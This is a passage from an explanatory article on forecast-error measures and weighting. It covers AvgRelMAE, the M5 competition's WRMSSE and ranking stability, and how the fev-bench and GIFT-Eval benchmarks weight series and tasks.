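The last row adds up to 0.669. Dividing by the six forecasts gives 0.112, and the exponential of that is 1.118, so X's errors are on average 11.8% larger than Y's. With X as the benchmark, the result is 0.894, the reciprocal of 1.118. The arithmetic mean instead gives 1.31 for X relative to Y and 1.05 for Y relative to X, so each method looks worse than the other.

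When two methods share a benchmark, its errors cancel in AvgRelMAE, so neither the choice of benchmark nor a tiny denominator can change the methods' order. But AvgRelMAE gives the ratio for capers as much weight as the ratio for milk, so it still ranks Y ahead of X in the shop, even though acting on Y's milk forecasts cost nearly twice as much as acting on X's.

A geometric mean has trouble with errors of zero instead. One perfect forecast makes the whole average zero, and a perfect benchmark leaves the ratio undefined, so Davydenko and Fildes require every MAE to be above zero. *This Time is Different* adds 0.00001 to each score before taking logarithms. This keeps the result finite, but a series with zero error then adds the logarithm of 0.00001, about −11.5, to the sum, which lowers it as much as halving the error on about 17 other series.

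AvgRelMAE can also be biased when test periods are very short. With a single forecast per series, it becomes a geometric mean of individual error ratios, which favors methods whose errors are mostly small and occasionally huge. Davydenko and Fildes simulated two methods with the same mean squared error, one of which made many small errors and a few extreme ones. Measured by the geometric mean, that method's errors were 31% lower than the other's. In their experiments, this kind of bias became negligible with more than four or five forecasts per series.

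### Did the experts improve the forecasts?

Davydenko and Fildes used the measures to test whether experts' corrections improved a company's forecasts. At a European maker of household and personal care products, software forecast next month's demand for each product, and experts then corrected the forecasts by hand. The data cover 412 products and 6,882 monthly forecasts from March 2004 to July 2007. The experts changed 4,779 of the forecasts, raising 3,394 and lowering 1,385. Each cell below gives the change in the error measure after the corrections, so a minus sign means the corrections helped.

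| Measure | Raised forecasts | Lowered forecasts | All changed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | +58% | −36% | +19% |
| Median percentage error | −19% | −28% | −20% |
| MASE | 0% | −26% | −6% |
| MAD/Mean | +14% | −27% | +3% |
| MAD/Mean, trimmed | +3% | −28% | −6% |
| AvgRelMAE | −4% | −29% | −10% |

MAD/Mean divides absolute errors by the series' mean demand, much as the averaged WAPE does. The trimmed version leaves out the largest 5% and the smallest 5% of values.

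Lowering forecasts improved accuracy on every measure. The results for raised forecasts differ, so a manager deciding whether experts should keep raising them would reach a different conclusion depending on the measure used. The experts' upward corrections made accuracy much worse under MAPE, made no difference under MASE, and cut errors by 4% under AvgRelMAE. The MAPE result is so bad because the experts' worst upward corrections tended to fall in months when demand turned out low, and MAPE divides by that low demand.

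Over all the changed forecasts, MASE fell by about 6% and AvgRelMAE by 10%, so the choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean affected the size of the improvement but not its direction. MAD/Mean rose slightly but fell after trimming, which suggests that a few extreme errors caused the rise.

Davydenko and Fildes also found that the experts improved 57% of the forecasts they changed, including 53% of those they raised and 66% of those they lowered. None of these percentages reflects what the products were worth. Davydenko and Fildes say that weighting by a characteristic such as profitability is sometimes desirable, but they weight by the number of forecasts, so a corrected forecast for a niche shampoo counts as much as one for the company's best-seller.

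### What medians, trimming, ranks and wins throw away

Geometric averaging is one of several ways to limit the influence of extreme series. The others discard information. For example, method F might have relative errors of 0.8 on four series and 3.0 on the fifth, while method G has 0.9 on the same four and 1.0 on the fifth.

| Summary over the five series | Method F | Method G | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
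| Mean (MASE) | 1.24 | 0.92 | G |
| Geometric mean | 1.04 | 0.92 | G |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.9 | F |
| Mean without the highest and lowest value | 0.8 | 0.9 | F |
| Average rank | 1.2 | 1.8 | F |
| Share of series won | 80% | 20% | F |

The median depends only on the middle of the list, so F's median would be 0.8 whether its error on the fifth series were 3 or 3 million. Trimming cuts a fixed share of values from each end. Relative errors have a long tail only at the high end, so trimming removes large failures from the top and ordinary successes from the bottom, which makes the average too low. Davydenko and Fildes therefore advise against trimming MASE. The logarithms of the ratios are more symmetric, and trimming 5% of them from each end changed AvgRelMAE in their data only from 0.90 to 0.89.

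Average rank, which ignores how large the errors are, also depends on which other methods are included. Suppose A beats B on three series out of five, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. Now add two methods that finish behind both on those three series and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank rises to 2.2 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither method's forecasts have changed. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that this dependence also affects significance tests based on average ranks, so the difference between two methods can be significant with one set of competitors and insignificant with another. They recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared.

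The share of series won has similar shortcomings. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that account for planned interventions, reports an average win rate but warns that this measure ignores the size of differences and changes as models are added or removed. Davydenko and Fildes point out that two methods often tie on slow-moving products because their forecasts are identical, so a method can win on fewer than half the series and still be the better one.

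Ebrahim and colleagues simulated a slow-moving product for which a sale occurs in 30% of periods and averages five units. TimesFM-3 was slightly less accurate than repeating the last value on 65% to 72% of the series, yet its mean MASE was clearly lower. The last value is zero in about 70% of the series, and a forecast of zero is hard to beat on absolute error. In the remaining series, repeating the last value means forecasting a sale in each of the next twelve periods, which produces large errors that raise the mean.

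### Ranks or means?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the Danish series to argue for ranks. Their ranking of methods on the electricity group was the same with and without that series, and they chose average rank as their main comparison. In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) recommended the opposite. They studied forecasts of quantiles, the levels that demand should stay below with a given probability, which shops use to set safety stocks.

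Corani and colleagues simulated outcomes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One model used the true distribution and the other assumed a standard deviation of 0.85, so its high quantiles were too low. They scored both models on 100,000 test sets with pinball loss, which at the 90% level penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The table shows the share of test sets on which the wrong model scored better.

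| Quantile | 4 outcomes per test set | 28 outcomes | 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 38% | 29% |
| 99% | 91% | 58% | 37% |

The mean score favoured the true model in all six cases. Average rank and the median both chose the wrong model wherever the share is above 50%. The geometric mean of ratios chose the wrong model with four outcomes per test set and the true one with 28. These errors arise because shortfalls are rare and expensive. In about 55% of the test sets with four outcomes, no outcome exceeds even the lower of the two 90% quantiles, so the model that stocked too little looks better because it had less left over. It loses in the other test sets, but ranks don't reflect the size of those losses.

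Corani and colleagues then compared the Poisson model with the negative binomial model, which allows for larger spikes, on three real collections of slow-moving demand series. At the 97.5% and 99.5% levels, the negative binomial had the better mean score in every collection and for every length of test period. But on the shop-level series of M5, the Poisson model had the better average rank at the 99.5% level, even with all 28 days of test data. The true model is unknown, but Corani and colleagues take the negative binomial to be right because earlier research on slow-moving demand supports it and the ranks move towards it as the test period gets longer.

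They repeated the comparison with three denominators: the naive scale, the mean of the history, and the score of a simple reference forecast on the history. The mean score selected the same model each time, even though they suspect the naive scale inflates the influence of the slowest sellers. This is reassuring about the choice of scale, but the comparison covers only two models. They advise checking any result with at least two denominators. A degenerate series such as the Danish one needs a separate check before averaging, because its huge score comes from the denominator and reflects no real loss.

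### None of the repairs adds cost

The stake in each series, v_i, is the cost of the naive forecast's typical miss. In the example of methods F and G, F saves 0.1 per unit of stake on the first four series and loses 2.0 on the fifth, so it costs less than G only if the fifth series holds less than 4.8% of the total stakes. A power plant that doesn't exist has no stake, so the median gives the right answer in that case. With equal stakes the fifth series holds 20%, and the plain mean gives the right answer. None of the six summaries in that table uses the stakes. In the five-series example with one large and four small series, all six lead to choosing method B, even when every unit of error costs the same and B is the more expensive method.

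AvgRelMAE can weight series by their stakes instead of their number of forecasts. This works well if the two methods have similar errors, because the logarithm of a ratio near 1 is close to the ratio minus 1, so the weighted sum tracks the difference in cost. It works less well for large failures. The geometric mean would favour F until the fifth series held 9.7% of the total stakes, about twice the correct limit, because the logarithm shrinks the threefold error but not its cost.

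## How did the rankings in the M5 sales competition depend on the measure?

In the example of one large and four small series, which of the two invented methods won depended on the measure. The M5 forecasting competition, held in 2020, allows the same comparison with real forecasts. Thousands of teams forecast the same Walmart sales. The organisers ranked them by one measure, and researchers later ranked the leading entries by others.

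*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest in which 5,507 teams competed for $50,000 by forecasting Walmart's daily unit sales. Walmart supplied the sales of 3,049 products in ten shops in California, Texas and Wisconsin from January 2011 to June 2016, together with prices and a calendar of events. The teams had to forecast the last 28 days, from 23 May to 19 June 2016. Each product in each shop makes one series, 30,490 in all. The organisers also scored sums of these series, such as a product's sales across a state or a department's sales in one shop, up to the total for all ten shops, which brought the number of series to 42,840 on 12 levels.

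### WRMSSE, step by step

The official measure was the weighted root mean squared scaled error, or WRMSSE. It takes four steps:

1. Add up the forecasts for the 30,490 product-in-a-shop series to get forecasts for the other 12,350 series.
2. Compute RMSSE on each of the 42,840 series. The history starts on the day of a product's first sale, because Walmart introduced many of the products after 2011.
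3. Give each series a weight: its dollar sales in the 28 days before the test period, divided by the dollar sales of all ten shops in those days, divided by 12.
4. Multiply each RMSSE by its weight and add up the results.

Each of the 12 levels covers all the sales once, so the weights on each level add up to 1/12. The single series for the whole company therefore counts as much as the 30,490 series for individual products in individual shops combined.

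The shop with milk and capers can serve as a two-level version. Over the five days of history, it sold 510 cartons of milk at €1 each and 20 jars of capers at, say, €3 each. Milk then accounts for 89.5% of revenue and capers for 10.5%. Each level gets half the weight.

| | Weight | RMSSE of X | RMSSE of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both products together | 0.500 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Milk | 0.447 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
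| Capers | 0.053 | 1.63 | 0.82 |
| Weighted sum (WRMSSE) | | 0.55 | 0.98 |

X wins easily, although Y has the lower plain average RMSSE across the two products, 0.91 to 1.06. Milk counts for more than its own weight because its errors also make up most of the errors in the total.

Makridakis and colleagues weighted series by dollar sales to identify methods that help a retailer forecast the series that bring in the most money. In M4, the previous competition, all 100,000 series counted equally, but most of them were unrelated. Makridakis and colleagues weighted M5's 12 levels equally because the competition was not tied to any particular decision, so there was no obvious reason to favour one level. They had no data on Walmart's stock-holding costs or lost sales, so they used dollar sales as a proxy for cost. With a scaled error, these weights overstate the importance of fast sellers.

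### The winners on each level

YeonJun Im, then an undergraduate in South Korea, won by averaging models built with LightGBM. Matthias Anderer came second. The table compares their scores with those of SHJ, the team that finished eighth.

| Level | Series | Im (1st) | Anderer (2nd) | SHJ (8th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 1 | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.279 |
| State | 3 | 0.310 | 0.294 | 0.357 |
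| Shop | 10 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Category | 3 | 0.277 | 0.246 | 0.336 |
| Department | 7 | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.406 |
| Category in a state | 9 | 0.390 | 0.381 | 0.429 |
| Department in a state | 21 | 0.474 | 0.481 | 0.498 |
| Category in a shop | 30 | 0.480 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Department in a shop | 70 | 0.573 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| Product | 3,049 | 0.966 | 1.023 | 0.956 |
| Product in a state | 9,147 | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.922 |
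| Product in a shop | 30,490 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.878 |
| Average (WRMSSE) | 42,840 | 0.520 | 0.528 | 0.547 |

SHJ beat Im on the three lowest levels, which contain 42,686 of the 42,840 series, but lost on the nine levels above, which contain the other 154. Anderer's entry ranked 48th or 49th among the 50 best entries on each of the three lowest levels.

Weighting the levels equally also gives the upper levels more influence on the ranking, because the entries' scores differ more at those levels. Among the top 50 entries, scores for the whole company range from 0.162 to 0.359, while scores for products in single shops range from 0.875 to 0.912.

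The organisers also ranked the same 50 entries by RMSSE on each of the 42,840 series and averaged the ranks, so that every series counted equally. SHJ came first, Im 13th and Anderer 47th. The rank correlation between this order and the official one, calculated from the two published lists, is 0.07, so the two orders are almost unrelated. In M4, the five most accurate methods also had the five best average ranks. Makridakis and colleagues concluded that the M5 winners had concentrated on expensive and fast-moving products, as the measure encouraged them to do.

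Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, compared the leaders with the organisers' best benchmark, which applies exponential smoothing to each product in each shop and adds up the results. On WRMSSE, Im's forecasts were 22% better than this benchmark and Anderer's were 21% better. But Im's had a lower mean squared error than the benchmark on 58.5% of the individual series, and Anderer's on only 6.7%. Kolassa attributes much of this difference to Anderer submitting whole numbers. If a product sells an average of 0.3 units a day, a forecast of 0.3 minimises squared error, but a whole-number forecast has to be 0 or 1. The benchmark beat all five prize-winning entries on 19.3% of the series.

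Anderer's forecasts are a better choice than the benchmark for a planner who needs next month's sales for a state, but someone comparing forecasts product by product would reject them.

### How far do the measures agree?

Hewamalage and colleagues ranked M5 entries by nine measures and computed the rank correlation between every pair of rankings. The table shows four of the nine measures.

| | MAE | MASE | Price-weighted MAE | WRMSSE |
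|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| MASE | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Price-weighted MAE | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| WRMSSE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Fifty entries form 1,225 pairs. If the two sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.70 means that the two measures order about a quarter of those pairs (some 300) differently, and a correlation of 0.27 means that they order about four in ten differently. Switching between absolute and squared errors changed the rankings much less. The rank correlation was 0.94 between MASE and RMSSE, and 0.93 between their price-weighted versions.

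Hewamalage and colleagues ranked only the 50 entries with the lowest WRMSSE, out of 5,507, and most of those whose methods are known used LightGBM in similar ways. The rankings would probably have agreed better if they had included the poor entries that would have ranked near the bottom on every measure. These correlations are therefore a fair guide for a company choosing among a few strong methods, but of little use for choosing between, for instance, LightGBM and the naive forecast.

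The MASE in the table also differs from the plain average over all series. For their scale-free measures, Hewamalage and colleagues averaged the errors within each level and then across the 12 levels, to show the effect of the upper levels. If they did the same for the correlations, the 0.70 is for a MASE that already weights the levels as M5 did, and a plain MASE would agree less with WRMSSE. The correlation of 0.07 for average ranks is some evidence of this.

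The low figures for the price-weighted MAE have a different cause. As printed, its formula counts volume twice, because it weights errors in units by dollar sales instead of price, and the hierarchy makes this worse. If a method misses the company total by 2,000 units a day and a typical product in a shop by one or two, the company level adds about a thousand times as much to the score, because both levels have a total weight of 1/12. The measure therefore comes close to ranking entries by how well they forecast the largest totals. The study did not score the entries by unit errors multiplied by price, so its 0.27 does not estimate how well a ranking by MASE agrees with a ranking by the dollar value of errors.

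### Level or weights?

Unlike a plain average of RMSSE over the 30,490 original series, WRMSSE also includes sums of those series and weights each series by its dollar sales. Either difference could have changed the ranking. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) provides evidence on each separately.

One study added the M5 sales up to months and compared seven simple methods, including a baseline that takes sales from the same month of last year and adjusts them for recent momentum. The study weighted all series on a level equally. The baseline came first on the company, state and shop totals, fourth for categories and departments within shops, and last for products within shops. When the study added five large pretrained models, the baseline came second of 12 on the company total and was still last for products within shops.

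To test the effect of weights, they used data from their own firm, a marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site work. There the baseline ranked second of 19 methods on the market total and 23rd of 25 on the 1,887 individual customers. Weighting the customers by their average volume, with the level of aggregation unchanged, moved it only from 23rd to 20th. The level matters so much because the customers' ups and downs cancel out in the total. In a typical month the market total moves by 7% of its average level, whereas the median customer moves by 32%, and a method that copies last year's values also copies their random variation. On Australian tourism data, where even the most detailed series are smooth, the baseline still fell from first to last, but only one of its six rivals was significantly better.

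The test of weights is weak because it covers only one method, which did badly on large and small customers alike. Weights change the order of methods only when their relative accuracy depends on the size of the series, as it did for LightGBM and the neural network on the fast and slow lines discussed earlier. In M5, though, the scores by level suggest that the 154 series in the upper levels affected the ranking more than the dollar weights did.

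### Would the same entries win on other data?

A company reading a ranking wants to know which method will do well next time. Hewamalage and colleagues tested this by splitting the 30,490 series randomly into two halves of 15,245, building the full hierarchy in each half, and ranking the entries on both. They call the average rank correlation over 76 splits the *rank stability* of a measure.

| Measure | Top 5 entries | Top 50 entries |
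|---|---|---|
| WRMSSE | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Price-weighted MAE | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| MAE | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| MASE, averaged level by level | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| MASE, all series pooled | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.3 among five entries means, for example, that the winner on one half comes fourth on the other, the second moves up to first, the fourth to second, and the other two stay where they are. Some reordering was to be expected, because the five leading entries had official scores of 0.520, 0.528, 0.536, 0.536 and 0.536. The third, fourth and fifth differ only in the fourth decimal place, so almost any change in the data will reorder them.

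Pooled over all the series, MASE, RMSSE, SMAPE and the average of the series' own WAPEs each gave the top five the same order on both halves of every split. SMAPE is a percentage error that divides each miss by the average of forecast and actual. A pooled average gives 99.6% of the weight to the three lowest levels and one part in 42,840 to the company total.

### The effective number of series

Averages become steadier with more series, but only if the series share the weight. Suppose method A's error minus method B's error varies from series to series with variance σ², independently. The variance of a weighted average of these gaps is

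σ² × (w_1² + … + w_m²) / (w_1 + … + w_m)²

With equal weights this comes to σ²/m. With unequal weights it equals what an equally weighted average would have over a smaller number of series,

effective number of series = (w_1 + … + w_m)² / (w_1² + … + w_m²)

If one of 100 series has a weight of 99 and the others have a weight of 1 each, the weights add up to 198 and their squares add up to 9,801 + 99 = 9,900. The effective number of series is 198² / 9,900 = 3.96, so the weighted average over all 100 is about as noisy as a plain average over four. In the example with one large and four small series, weights of 100, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective number of 1.08, so the comparison by cost depends almost entirely on how well each method happens to do on the large series.

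M5's 42,840 series fall into 12 levels, and each level has the same total weight, whether it contains one series or 30,490. If the series within each level were also weighted equally, the effective number of series would be 68, which is 144 divided by the sum of 1/(number of series) over the levels. The true number is lower because dollar sales are unequal within levels and because the levels are not independent. For example, a bad forecast for milk in Texas also worsens the forecasts for the state and the company.

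Suppose B's relative error is lower than A's by 0.05 on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 across series. With equal weights on 15,245 series, the average gap has a standard error of 0.004, and A will practically never come out ahead. With an effective number of 68 series, the standard error is 0.06, and A comes out ahead about one time in five. In that case, the better method differs between two halves of the data roughly one time in three.

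The concentration of sales in popular products reduces the effective number of series much less than the hierarchy does. If sales of products in single shops are as concentrated as Iyer and Dabbeeru found for M5 items, where 37% of items made up 80% of sales, revenue weights cut the effective number on the lowest level from 30,490 to at most about 17,000, which is still large. The rank stabilities are consistent with this. When Hewamalage and colleagues ranked the top 50 submissions on each level separately, the dollar-weighted RMSSE had a rank stability of 0.93 for products in single shops, against 0.99 without the weights. For shops, states, categories and departments, the weighted measure's stability was between 0.60 and 0.80.

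All 12 levels together gave only 0.56, worse than any single level, although the combination contains the most data. Hewamalage and colleagues suspect that the rankings on different levels conflict, and the organisers' scores support this. Among the top 50 entries, the ten best on the company total averaged 0.898 on products in single shops, while the ten worst on the company total averaged 0.886, where lower is better. When an entry is strong on the aggregated levels but weak on the detailed ones, the two partly cancel in the combined score. This brings the entries' scores closer together, so noise has more effect on their order.

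### A small weight for the top level

The noise comes from the company total, which can be kept but given less weight. Hewamalage and colleagues tested this using only the company level and the product-in-a-shop level, varying the company level's weight from 0 to 1. Stability fell as the weight rose, though slowly at first. It stayed close to that of the product-in-a-shop level alone up to a weight of about 0.05 for the top 50 entries, or 0.18 for the top 10. It recovered somewhat at weights near 1, presumably because only one of the conflicting rankings was then left.

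With a weight of 0.05, the company total still counts about 1,600 times as much as an average series on the lowest level, compared with 30,490 times if the two levels had equal weights. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the effective number of series from 4 to about 395, again ignoring the differences in dollar sales within the lowest level. That is far fewer than the 30,490 series on the lowest level, but several hundred are often enough to tell two methods apart.

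The smaller weight also changes the winner. Im's error was 0.199 on the company total and 0.884 on products in shops. The third-placed team, Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong, had errors of 0.236 and 0.875. With equal weights on the two levels, Im leads by 0.54 to 0.56. With a weight of 0.05 on the company total, Jeon and Seong lead by 0.843 to 0.850. The order changes when the weight on the company total is about 0.2. Nobody derived the 0.05 from what errors cost Walmart, and a company that plans warehouses and lorries from its totals may well have reason to use a weight above 0.2 despite the noise.

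Hewamalage and colleagues point out that stability is necessary for a useful ranking but not sufficient. Ranking the entries alphabetically by name would be perfectly stable. Their results for SMAPE are a less obvious example. Two of the prize-winning M5 teams had multiplied their forecasts by correction factors, so the study looked for the constant multiplier that would most improve each entry on each measure. For products in single shops, SMAPE had a rank stability of 1.00, but the multiplier that minimised it was zero for every entry. On a day without sales, any positive forecast, however small, gets the maximum SMAPE of 200%, so forecasting zero is safest.

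### Other weeks

Because splitting the products in half leaves the dates the same, Hewamalage and colleagues also split the test period, comparing the ranking of the top 50 entries on the first 14 days with their ranking on the last 14. The correlation was −0.14 for WRMSSE and between −0.20 and 0.10 for the other eight measures. Chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.14 in size between two unrelated rankings of 50 entries, so the WRMSSE result doesn't support their conclusion that the better entries in the first fortnight tended to be the worse ones in the second. It is safer to conclude that the first fortnight's ranking didn't help predict the second's. As they acknowledge, the later days were also further from the forecast origin, so the comparison mixes the effect of different dates with that of forecasting further ahead. The rankings held up much better on products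 in single shops, with correlations of 0.74 for WRMSSE and 0.91 for MASE.

In *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, Ma and Fildes (2021) removed the difference in horizon by forecasting five consecutive 28-day windows, the last of which was the official test period. They tried two LightGBM models of the kind the leading teams used. The recursive model forecasts one day at a time and uses its own forecasts as inputs for later days, while the direct model forecasts all 28 days directly. They also built a middle-out model, which forecasts sales for each department in each shop (70 series) and divides the result among the products according to their recent sales, and they reran Im's winning combination from the published code. The table gives the WRMSSE.

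| Window | Recursive | Direct | Middle-out | Im's combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.534 | 0.617 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.631 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| 4 | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.576 | 0.634 |
| 5 (official test) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.518 |
| Average | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.563 | 0.584 |

The direct model would have won the competition, but in the window four weeks earlier it was the worst of the four models. The middle-out model would have finished around 34th, yet it beat the winning combination in the other four windows and had the best average. Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery". For products in single shops, by contrast, the recursive model beat the direct and middle-out models in all five windows.

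They trace the difference to the way errors add up. The variance of the error in a total is the sum of the variances of the single errors plus twice the sum of the covariances between them. With 30,490 series, each with an error variance of 1, and no correlation between the errors, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 175. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,050. A heatwave or a missed holiday can produce such a correlation by pushing all the forecasts slightly off in the same direction, and the effect hardly shows in the errors for single products. Ma and Fildes found that the average correlation between errors changed from window to window. Of the models they compared, the recursive model had the lowest average correlation in window 4, when it did best, and the highest on most of the upper levels in window 5.

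They advise organisers of future competitions to score entries on several test windows instead of one. This is a better way to reduce noise than equal weighting if the money really is concentrated in a few series. Equal weights make the ranking more stable by averaging in thousands of errors that cost little, but this changes what the ranking measures. Extra windows reduce the noise without changing the weights. If the windows were independent, five of them would raise M5's effective number of series from at most 68 to at most 340 and cut the noise in a comparison of two methods by a little more than half.

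## Why do public benchmarks weight series equally, and do their rankings depend on it?

The M5 organisers had data from one company, Walmart, and could at least argue about which of its series mattered most. Public benchmarks mix data from many organisations, and most of them now compare *pretrained forecasting models*, which developers train once on a large collection of series and users apply to their own data without further training. Developers run their models on a fixed set of forecasting tasks, and a public leaderboard ranks the models by an average of their scores.

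### The case for equal weights

Benchmark maintainers want to know which method works well in general, but they can't know who will use the results. The difference in cost between two methods is the sum of v_i × d_i, where v_i is the stake in series i (the cost of the naive forecast's typical miss) and d_i is the gap between the methods' relative errors. Maintainers who know nothing about the stakes have no reason to expect a larger one in any particular series. The expected difference in cost is then the expected stake times the sum of the gaps, which has the same sign as the difference in MASE, so equal weighting is their best available guess.

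Another reason for equal weighting is that series are measured in different units. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 forecasting tasks, including Belgian electricity prices, hospital admissions in Riyadh and carbon emissions by country, and their raw errors can't be added because they have no common unit. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides each model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. Equal-weight averages over data sets with different units then have a clear meaning.

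Maintainers also want to keep a single series or data set from deciding the result, as one nearly constant Danish power series did in a mean MASE. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) adopted average ranks for this reason.

Sometimes the stakes are equal, or nearly equal, across series. One fev-bench task covers weekly COVID figures for 214 local authorities in the United Kingdom. A council planning for its own cases gains nothing from a good forecast for another council, so a health agency recommending one method to all of them could reasonably count each council once. If the agency paid for all the beds, it would have to give the large councils more weight. The stakes are also equal for a firm that sells forecasts to 40 shops at the same subscription price and loses a subscriber, large or small, when its forecasts are poor.

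Not knowing what errors cost is a strong argument for equal weights between data sets but a doubtful one within a single data set. The 30,490 M5 series, for example, come from one retailer and all count units sold. Even without knowing the unit costs, anyone who sees the sales figures can guess that errors on fast sellers cost more in total.

### What the benchmarks count equally

GIFT-Eval, which Salesforce researchers maintain, covers 144,246 series in 97 configurations, each a combination of data set, frequency and forecast length. It measured point forecasts by MAPE in 2024 but has since switched to MASE. *t0* (2026) describes MASE as dividing each series' error by the seasonal naive error on that series' own history. For forecasts of the whole distribution, GIFT-Eval uses the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which it approximates by the *weighted quantile loss*, according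 to *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026). This loss divides the summed pinball losses of all series in a data set by their total volume in the test period, so it is the counterpart of pooled WAPE for quantile forecasts. GIFT-Eval's two headline columns therefore weight the series within a data set differently.

Shchur and colleagues chose MASE and the *scaled quantile loss* for fev-bench. The scaled quantile loss divides each series' pinball loss by the series' past seasonal naive error, the same scaling MASE uses. They cite the M4 and M5 competitions as precedents, though M5 also weighted its scaled errors by dollar sales, which fev-bench doesn't do. They publish WAPE and weighted quantile loss as supplementary results.

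| | Errors divided by | Series within a task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, MASE | past seasonal naive error of each series | equal weight | geometric mean |
| GIFT-Eval, CRPS | actual volume in the test period | weight by size of error | geometric mean, average rank |
| fev-bench, MASE and scaled quantile loss | past seasonal naive error of each series | equal weight | geometric mean, win rate |
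| fev-bench, WAPE and weighted quantile loss | actual volume in the test period | weight by size of error | geometric mean, win rate |

To combine the tasks, both benchmarks divide a model's error on each task by the seasonal naive forecast's error and take the geometric mean of the ratios. In fev-bench, one minus this mean is the *skill score*. A skill score of 40% means that the model's errors are typically 40% smaller than the seasonal naive forecast's. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 to reduce the effect of extreme results.

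The *average win rate* is the share of comparisons with other models, task by task, in which a model has the lower error. Shchur and colleagues prove that it orders models exactly as the average rank does, because with M models

average win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

Chronos-2, Amazon's pretrained model, had a win rate of 87.2% among the 21 models under MASE, so its average rank was about 3.6. Elo ratings put the models in the same order as win rate and average rank when every model runs on every task.

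Not every newer benchmark uses scaled errors. *WhatIf-Bench* mainly uses weighted quantile loss, with WAPE for point forecasts. With both measures, large errors in large series dominate the score within a task.

### How much one series weighs

The implicit weights follow from the formula for the geometric mean. Suppose a benchmark has R tasks, and series i belongs to a task with n series on which the model has a certain MASE. If the model's MAE on series i rises by one unit, the logarithm of its overall score rises by approximately

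1 / (R × n × Q_i × MASE on that task)

A series thus has less weight if it fluctuates more or shares its task with many others. It also has less weight if the model does badly on the task as a whole, because the score depends on the proportional change in each task's error. Under pooled WAPE, the same unit of error adds 1 / (R × total of the MAEs in the task) for every series in the task. Switching from MASE to WAPE therefore changes the weights within tasks, but each task still has a weight of 1/R.

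fev-bench has one task for the Belgian electricity price and one for all 30,490 daily M5 sales series. A 10% cut in a model's error on the Belgian price improves its score as much as a 10% cut in its MASE over all the daily M5 series.

The weights in GIFT-Eval are about as uneven. Its 99,974 economic and financial series make up 69% of the total but fill only 6 of the 97 configurations, while its 2,036 energy series fill 32. An average energy series therefore has about 260 times the weight of an average economic or financial one. These configuration counts are inferred from the average ranks that Aksu and colleagues published for each domain.

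GIFT-Eval's average runs over configurations, not series, which Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) overlook when they criticise the benchmark in *QUITOBENCH*. They classify series by the strength of their trend, their seasonality and their regularity, and find that 50.7% of GIFT-Eval's series have little of any of the three. They conclude that this group dominates the average, as it would if the average ran over series.

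Some developers average over series. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) combines its results on the older M1, M3, M4 and tourism collections with weights proportional to the number of series. M4 has 100,000 series, so it almost entirely determines that average. The same paper reports GIFT-Eval results as a geometric mean over data sets, so "equal weighting" means equal weight per series in one result and per data set in the other.

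Shchur and colleagues tested whether the rankings depend on the weights between tasks. They recalculated the scores with equal total weight for each of seven domains, and then for each of six groups of frequencies, from minutes to years. The first three places stayed the same. Lower in the ranking, TFT, a neural network trained separately for each task, led a combination of classical statistical methods by 51.4% to 45.5% in win rate when tasks had equal weight, but trailed it by 45.5% to 52.7% when frequency groups did. They did not change the weights of series within a task.

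### The same forecasts under MASE and WAPE

*TimeRSI* (2026) describes a system in which an AI coding agent adapts a pretrained forecasting model to each task. The paper lists fev-bench skill scores for that system and for the 31 models on the public leaderboard on October 10, 2026, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows the models ranked 1 to 4 and 9 to 14 under MASE.

| Model | Skill, MASE | Place | Skill, WAPE | Place |
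|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeRSI | 40.6% | 1 | 44.8% | 1 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 37.8% | 2 | 41.7% | 2 |
| ChakraTS | 36.9% | 3 | 40.6% | 3 |
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 4 | 39.4% | 4 |
| TS-ICL | 31.1% | 9 | 34.3% | 12 |
| Toto 2.0 (small) | 30.6% | 10 | 34.6% | 11 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 30.6% | 11 | 35.9% | 9 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 30.2% | 12 | 33.7% | 13 |
| TiRex | 30.0% | 13 | 33.6% | 14 |
| TabPFN-TS | 29.8% | 14 | 34.9% | 10 |

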